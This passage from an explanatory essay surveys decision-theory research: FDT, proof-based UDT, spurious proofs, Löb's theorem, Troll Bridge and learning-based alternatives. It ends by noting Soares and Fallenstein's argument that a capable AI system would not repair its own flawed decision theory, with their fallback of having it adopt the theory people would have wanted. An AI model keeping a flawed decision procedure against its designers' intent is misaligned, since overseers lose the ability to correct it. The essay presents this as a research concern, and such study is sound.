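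MacAskill's other argument is harder to answer. Most accounts of when a physical system runs an algorithm rely on a mapping from the system's states to the algorithm's steps, and a complicated system allows very many mappings. Some part of the American economy might happen to match the steps of the agent's algorithm. Then the economy, like the predictor, would be different if the algorithm returned something else, and the agent would have to weigh that difference when choosing between two boxes. FDT's defenders need a rule that counts the predictor as running the algorithm but excludes the economy.

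### Searching for proofs

Proof-based UDT does without a graph by treating the world itself as a program. Let E() be a program that computes how things turn out for the agent, and let A() be the agent's own program, which forms part of E(). The procedure looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can translate claims about what programs do into claims about numbers, so PA can serve for proofs about A() and E(). The whole procedure takes five lines:

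```
1  for each outcome o, from best to worst:
2      for each policy p:
3          if PA proves "if A() = p, then E() = o":
4              return p
5  return the first policy on the list
```

Line 1 starts with the best outcome, and line 2 tries each policy against it. Line 3 checks whether there is a proof that the policy leads to that outcome. If there is, line 4 returns the policy and the search ends. If not, the search moves to the next policy and, after the last policy, to the next-best outcome. Line 5 runs only if there is no proof for any pair of outcome and policy.

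Soares and Fallenstein apply this procedure to Retro Blackmail, leaving out the agent's chance to rewrite itself. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 if the researcher leaves the agent alone, −100 if the agent pays and −150 if it refuses after she has released the virus. The procedure first looks for a proof that paying leads to 0. There is none, because the researcher blackmails an agent that pays. It then looks for a proof that refusing leads to 0. The researcher makes her forecast from the same program, so if A() returns "refuse", she foresees the refusal and doesn't release the virus. One can write that reasoning out as a proof, so the procedure returns "refuse" and never reaches −100 or −150. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, it finds no proof that either act leads to 3, then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2.

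The procedure improves on the graph because nobody has to specify where the copies are. A proof that refusing leads to 0 must itself establish that the researcher's version of the program does what the agent does, whatever language she runs it in.

No computer could carry out line 3 in general, because that would require determining whether an endless search will ever succeed. Soares and Fallenstein accept this in a definition. A more serious problem is that the definition works only where the right proofs exist. If the world involves chance, a policy may make an outcome likely without guaranteeing it, so there is no proof that the policy leads to that outcome. The proofs may also be missing if other agents are searching for proofs about what UDT will choose. Even where the proofs exist, the agent can do badly, as Slepnev's number game showed.

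### An agent that always answers Low

The definition also gives a wrong answer in a very simple case. Suppose the acts High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and A() is a program that always returns Low. The best act is High, but suppose the procedure tries Med before High. It starts with the outcome 3 and looks for a proof that Med leads to it. It can prove from the code that A() does not return Med, so it can also prove "If A() returns Med, the outcome is 3", because anything follows from a false supposition. The procedure therefore returns Med. If it had tried High first, it would have returned High, but only by luck, since the same sort of proof would have been available even if High had led to 1.

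This can happen whenever PA can prove that the agent won't take some act. The deterministic program that was going to output "left" raised the same difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether the question makes sense for such a simple program and, if it does, whether a rock with "Low" written on it is also an agent.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a research associate at MIRI, showed that the fault disappears when the agent runs the proof search itself. A() is then the five-line procedure applied to E() and to A()'s own code, which is possible because programs can contain descriptions of themselves. Suppose PA could prove that this agent won't choose Med. It could then also prove that Med leads to the best outcome, and the agent would find that proof while considering the best outcome and choose Med, unless it had already found a proof for another policy. It can't choose Med, because PA would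 then have proved something false. So it must choose another policy that provably leads to the best outcome, and because it actually chooses that policy, it gets that outcome. If PA instead can't rule out any policy, every proof the agent finds describes a genuine connection. In both cases, the agent gets the best outcome it can prove is attainable.

An agent of this kind in effect follows the rule "if you can prove that you won't do something, do it". The abstract of Benson-Tilsen's 2014 MIRI report calls this "playing chicken with the universe" and describes it as the only way to guarantee the best behaviour for the class of agents he studied. That class is narrow, as it includes only agents that live in predictable worlds and search for proofs in a simple order they know. The result also concerns an agent that evaluates itself, whereas Soares and Fallenstein wanted a procedure that could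 evaluate any agent, including the one that always answers Low.

### The five-and-ten problem

Without the chicken rule, an agent that reasons about its own code can fail at a very easy choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants only money and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It spends a long time looking for a proof of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

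It ends up with the $5 because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. According to the theorem, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then one can prove the statement. The statement here is "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument has these steps:

1. Suppose the statement is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
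2. It then gets $5, so the first half of the statement is true.
3. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because anything follows from a false supposition.
4. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the agent's own axioms are enough to prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, the statement is provable.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that the $10 is worthless, and it can prove that only because it rejects the $10. More thinking doesn't help, since the proof is valid.

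The five-line procedure avoids this trap. Suppose it first checks whether taking the $5 leads to an outcome of $10. It could prove this only by proving that it won't take the $5, but it would then take the $5, contradicting the proof. So it finds no such proof, checks the $10 bill next, and takes it. Spurious proofs do damage only when they make an act look worse than it is, because the agent then avoids the act and never contradicts the proof. If a spurious proof made an act look better than it is, the agent would take the act and the proof's conclusion would be false.

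Other remedies are less reliable. An agent that searches for short proofs first will take the $10 here, because the genuine proof is very short. But in a more complicated world program, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes, so the agent may find the spurious one first. Adding some uncertainty doesn't help much either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the two bills can have the same problem when it reasons about that 95% case. People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might believe, absurdly, that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this does no harm because she still expects taking the $5 to be worse.

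Löb's theorem can also be useful. Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues studied programs that read each other's code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. The theorem implies that this program cooperates with a copy of itself.

### Probabilities under an impossible supposition

To handle chance, UDT would have to replace proofs with probabilities. If it used the probability of each outcome given that A() returns a particular policy, it would again face EDT's problem of conditioning on events with probability zero, because the agent provably won't choose some policies. FDT's formula uses a supposition instead of a conditional probability, but Schwarz complained in his referee report that Yudkowsky and Soares say too little about how the supposition works.

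He points out that mathematicians often suppose something impossible in order to refute it, and accept whatever follows from it. To show that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. An FDT agent who reasoned like this would have the same fault that made Med look best. She would conclude that if her algorithm returned "two boxes", box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

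Schwarz also doubts that the agent's credences would still obey the laws of probability. While she supposes that her algorithm returns "two boxes", she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic. But elementary arithmetic entails that the algorithm returns "one box", and the laws of probability require anyone who is certain of some axioms to be certain of whatever they entail. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT can adopt a theorem of Joyce's that derives expected utility maximisation from simpler conditions on preference, and the theorem assumes that credences obey those laws.

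He also worries about how much the supposition changes. Suppose that FDT in fact recommends one act in one problem and another in a second. When the agent supposes that FDT gives a different answer to the first problem, may she hold its answer to the second fixed? If she may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of doing something else in some other situation. The same question arose with the psychopath button.

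### Whether the supposition has to be impossible

Schwarz asked why an agent couldn't just suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, since that is possible. Kocurek favours CDT, but his 2024 conference paper, *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, develops this idea into a partial defence of FDT. The phrase "my algorithm" has two readings, as does "the winning number" in "the winning number might have been odd". If the winning number was 42, that sentence is false when read as being about 42, which could not have been odd, but true when read as being about whichever number was drawn, since the draw could have produced an odd one. Similarly, a particular function could not have returned a different output, but the agent could have had a different function. If "my algorithm" means whichever function the agent has, then "if my algorithm had returned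 'one box'" is an ordinary supposition about what she might have been like.

Kocurek thinks this reading is enough to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, smoking in the lesion case and staying in Damascus. It also suits people, who don't know which function describes their decision-making. The two readings are equivalent only if the agent is certain that a particular function is hers, and would remain certain even while supposing that the function returned a different output. Kocurek allows that a person might reach that state after years of therapy or invasive brain scans. A program that can read its own source code might reach it easily, and FDT was developed with such programs in mind.

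Yudkowsky and Soares considered having the agent suppose that she used another function, but rejected the idea because the predictor studied the one she has. Kocurek's reading avoids this problem if the agent supposes that she had the other function all along, so that the predictor would have studied that one. But whether the choices of two copies are connected then depends on how the copies came about. Suppose two programmers who have never met happen to write the same program, and the two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma. If one program had been written differently, the other would not have changed. The ordinary supposition therefore doesn't connect their choices, and each program defects. FDT was meant to connect them, just as it connects two calculators on opposite sides of the globe.

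Kocurek's second answer, for agents who are certain which function they run, deals with Schwarz's worry about probability. It draws on the example of an intuitionist, a logician who does not accept that every statement is either true or false. Her credence in "A or not A" may be less than 1, which breaks the laws of probability only if we read "not" in the usual way. If we use different symbols for her "not" and ours, we can describe her credences in our own terms, and they then obey the laws. Kocurek proposes to treat an impossible supposition similarly. The agent considers an ordinary possibility while interpreting some of her words differently, and her credences about that possibility can obey the laws of probability.

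This shows that the credences can be coherent, but it doesn't determine what they are. In one interpretation the algorithm returns "two boxes" and the predictor foresees it, and in another the algorithm returns "two boxes" and the predictor doesn't foresee it. FDT needs a reason to use the first. Kocurek acknowledges that only some interpretations are reasonable and that context determines which. He suggests that AI systems might learn from experience which dependencies serve them best, but would prefer a principled account.

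### Causal decision theory in a deterministic world

Causal theorists also face this problem in a deterministic world. They suppose only that the agent acts differently, but her act follows from the laws of nature and the distant past. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) sets out a dilemma that Adam Elga, following Ahmed, built on this fact. An agent is 90% confident in a set of deterministic laws, D. She can raise her hand or keep it down, and she faces two problems.

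In the first problem, raising her hand is a bet that D is true, and keeping it down is a bet for the same prize that D is false. Elga thinks that she should obviously raise it. The second problem involves H, the claim that the world began in one of the states from which, given D, it follows that she raises her hand. With the usual Newcomb amounts, the payoffs are these:

| | H is true | H is false |
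|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Keep it down | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

She can't affect H, which is about the past, so causal theorists say she should keep her hand down. Elga proved that no single set of credences supports both answers if the agent gives zero probability to anything that contradicts D and H.

To see why, suppose she holds the probability of H fixed at h. If she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is true, so the bet on D wins with probability at most h. If she keeps it down, D can be true only if H is false, so the bet against D wins with probability at least h. Betting on the laws therefore never looks better than betting against them, however confident she was in them initially. Now suppose instead that she holds her 90% confidence in D fixed. H is then at least 90% likely if she raises her hand and at most 10% likely if she doesn't. Raising it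 is worth at least $900,000 and keeping it down at most $101,000, so she raises it, which amounts to taking one box.

She could give both answers that causal theorists want if she held D and H fixed together. But then she would have to give some probability to a case in which the laws and the past entail one act and she performs the other. That is a contradiction, just like supposing that a fixed algorithm returns something other than what it does return. This is still less of a problem for CDT than for FDT, since it arises for CDT only when the payoffs depend on the laws or on very special facts about the past.

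Fusco defends CDT using Skyrms's model of deliberation. The prizes in a problem affect what the agent expects to do, and that expectation is evidence about what the laws predict. Her credences may therefore differ between the two problems by the time she acts. Elga's proof assumes that she has the same credences in both.

Fusco illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. In one problem, a predictor has left money where she expected the woman to be, either $10 in Hoboken or $15 in Secaucus. If the woman starts out 75% confident that the money is in Hoboken, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. As she leans towards staying, staying looks even better, so she stays. In another problem, the predictor has paid $20 into the woman's bank account if she expected her to stay, and another $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever the prediction. Going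 is $5 better, so she goes. She starts with the same credences in both problems, but ends up certain that she will stay in the first and certain that she will go in the second.

This is a good reply to the charge that CDT can't treat the two problems differently, but it doesn't make the supposition itself less strange. At any stage of her deliberation, an agent who keeps the same confidence in the laws and in H whichever act she considers must still give some weight to a contradiction.

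### Uncertainty about logic, and the troll under the bridge

Soares and Fallenstein hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help. An agent can know the laws of logic and a program's code without knowing what the program will return. An agent that is unsure of its own output can consider each possible output without supposing anything it knows to be false.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published such a theory, called logical induction, in which a reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will require. Garrabrant also conjectured that proof length might separate genuine consequences of a false supposition from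 spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a simple agent and world in which an intuitively spurious consequence passes that test.

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, presents a problem for many such proposals. An agent gains 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and nothing if it wades through the stream instead. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10. In the simplest version, the agent takes whichever act it can prove is best, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

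Suppose the agent crosses although it has proved that crossing leads to −10. It must also have proved that crossing leads to something better, or it would have waded. Since it does cross, the two conclusions contradict each other, so PA is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing leads to −10, and it wades.

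Wading is defensible for an agent that acts only on proof, because it can't prove that PA is consistent. Demski objects to the agent's reasoning, which makes it certain that the bridge would have blown up, as though crossing a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent. A version with probabilities makes the mistake plainer. Here the agent crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, which is a form of the chicken rule, and otherwise compares expected utilities. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent thought there was a 1% chance of that, crossing should be worth 9.8 to it. But a similar proof makes it certain that crossing leads to the explosion, so it values crossing at −10. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

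In Demski's version, the troll also punishes random crossings. An agent that uses logical induction and sometimes crosses at random may cross successfully for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds the proof and stops. An agent that learns from rewards without reasoning about proofs would keep crossing if it started out optimistic enough.

One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, since it could cross only by proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied that a chess player considering an unusual move has to work out what would follow from it on the board. If she reasons that she would have to be mad to play it, and that a mad player would lose, she may reject a good move only because she never plays it. The agent in the cosmic ray example made the same mistake.

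Agents need something like the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, but Troll Bridge shows that the rule lets in another bad proof. In a later essay, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski looks for an agent that crosses the bridge while still being certain of whatever it has proved. He mentions that an agent can cross easily if it has an independent notion of what its acts lead to, whether that notion rests on physical causes or logical ones. Researchers have been trying to define the logical version.

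### Learning instead of supposing

Another approach is to let the agent learn what its acts lead to by trying them. Demski and Garrabrant describe the limits of doing this at random. Random trials show what happens when nobody could have predicted the act, which can differ from what happens when the agent does it as a matter of policy. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may not foresee a theft that the agent commits on a random impulse, or may not think it worth punishing, so stealing can look profitable whenever the agent tries it. But an agent that stole as a matter of policy would not get the job.

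Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard of rationality based on learning that needs no logical counterfactuals. They start from a choice in which no agent that knows every logical truth can take the best option and know that it will. One option pays ½ for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program takes the sure ½ in this same problem, and otherwise nothing. If the agent knows that it will take the sure ½, the other option is worth 1, so it should take that instead. If it knows that it will take the other option, that option is worth nothing, so it should take the sure ½.

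Each agent faces a long series of decisions, and each time it chooses an option and estimates the reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a predicted reward. An agent meets the standard if its estimates are not too high on average in the long run and it treats hypotheses fairly. When a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the recommended option. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards on those tests fall further and further short of the predictions.

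In the example, one hypothesis always recommends the sure option and predicts a reward of ½. Its prediction is always correct, so the agent can't keep rejecting it, and the agent's own estimates must rise to at least ½. Since those estimates may not exceed the agent's rewards on average, the agent must earn ½. It can do so only by taking the sure option nearly every time, because the other option gives nothing whenever the agent takes it. The agent never has to decide what the rejected option would have given, and Oesterheld and colleagues' framework doesn't define such rewards.

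The standard applies only in the long run and to problems that keep coming, so it gives no guidance to someone who meets Newcomb's predictor once. It also settles less than FDT does about how to play against a copy. When agents of this kind play each other, they can settle on any outcome that gives each at least what it could guarantee for itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, each can guarantee 1 by defecting. Two such agents may therefore learn to cooperate and get 2 each, or they may keep defecting.

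Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, programmed an agent that can consider several hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. It chooses the policy that does best in the worst case those hypotheses allow. This approach, called infra-Bayesianism, suits an agent whose world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to be exactly right. It also lets the agent evaluate whole policies in worlds that respond to policies. Ordinary learning agents have trouble in such worlds. According to earlier work the paper cites, agents that learn a value for each act can settle only on acts that still look best once the agent expects to perform them.

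They tested the agent on a small Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the agent's policy, which may be to one-box with some probability. One-boxing is the better policy when her accuracy is above 55%, and the agent one-boxed above that figure and two-boxed below it. But the researchers had given it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way her forecast depends on the policy, and they say it had nothing to learn. Demski and Garrabrant had warned about such tests, because anyone who describes a problem as a function of what the agent does has already solved most of the problem by separating the agent from the rest of the world. The program also handles only problems that have finitely many outcomes and in which nothing carries over from one round to the next.

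### If the problem is too hard

None of these proposals is the general procedure that Soares and Fallenstein asked for in 2014. Proof search comes closest for an agent evaluating itself in a predictable world. For agents that weigh risks or share their world with other reasoners, the available theories either require a modeller to supply the logical counterfactual or replace it with a long run of experience. Demski allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that we may have to accept agents that fail it.

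Soares and Fallenstein considered the possibility that no satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals exists, or that people will build very capable systems before they find one. They had already argued from Retro Blackmail that such a system would not repair its own decision theory. Their fallback, based on a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is for designers to have the system work out which decision theory people would have wanted with more time to think, and adopt that one instead of the one its own judgement favoured.

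The designers would then not need a complete theory, but they would still have to trust the system to make that one decision well, using whatever decision theory it started with. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that present understanding is good enough even for that. If the designers settled for CDT as a starting point, they would still have to supply the causal graph it requires and specify which policies are available to the system and what counts as an observation.
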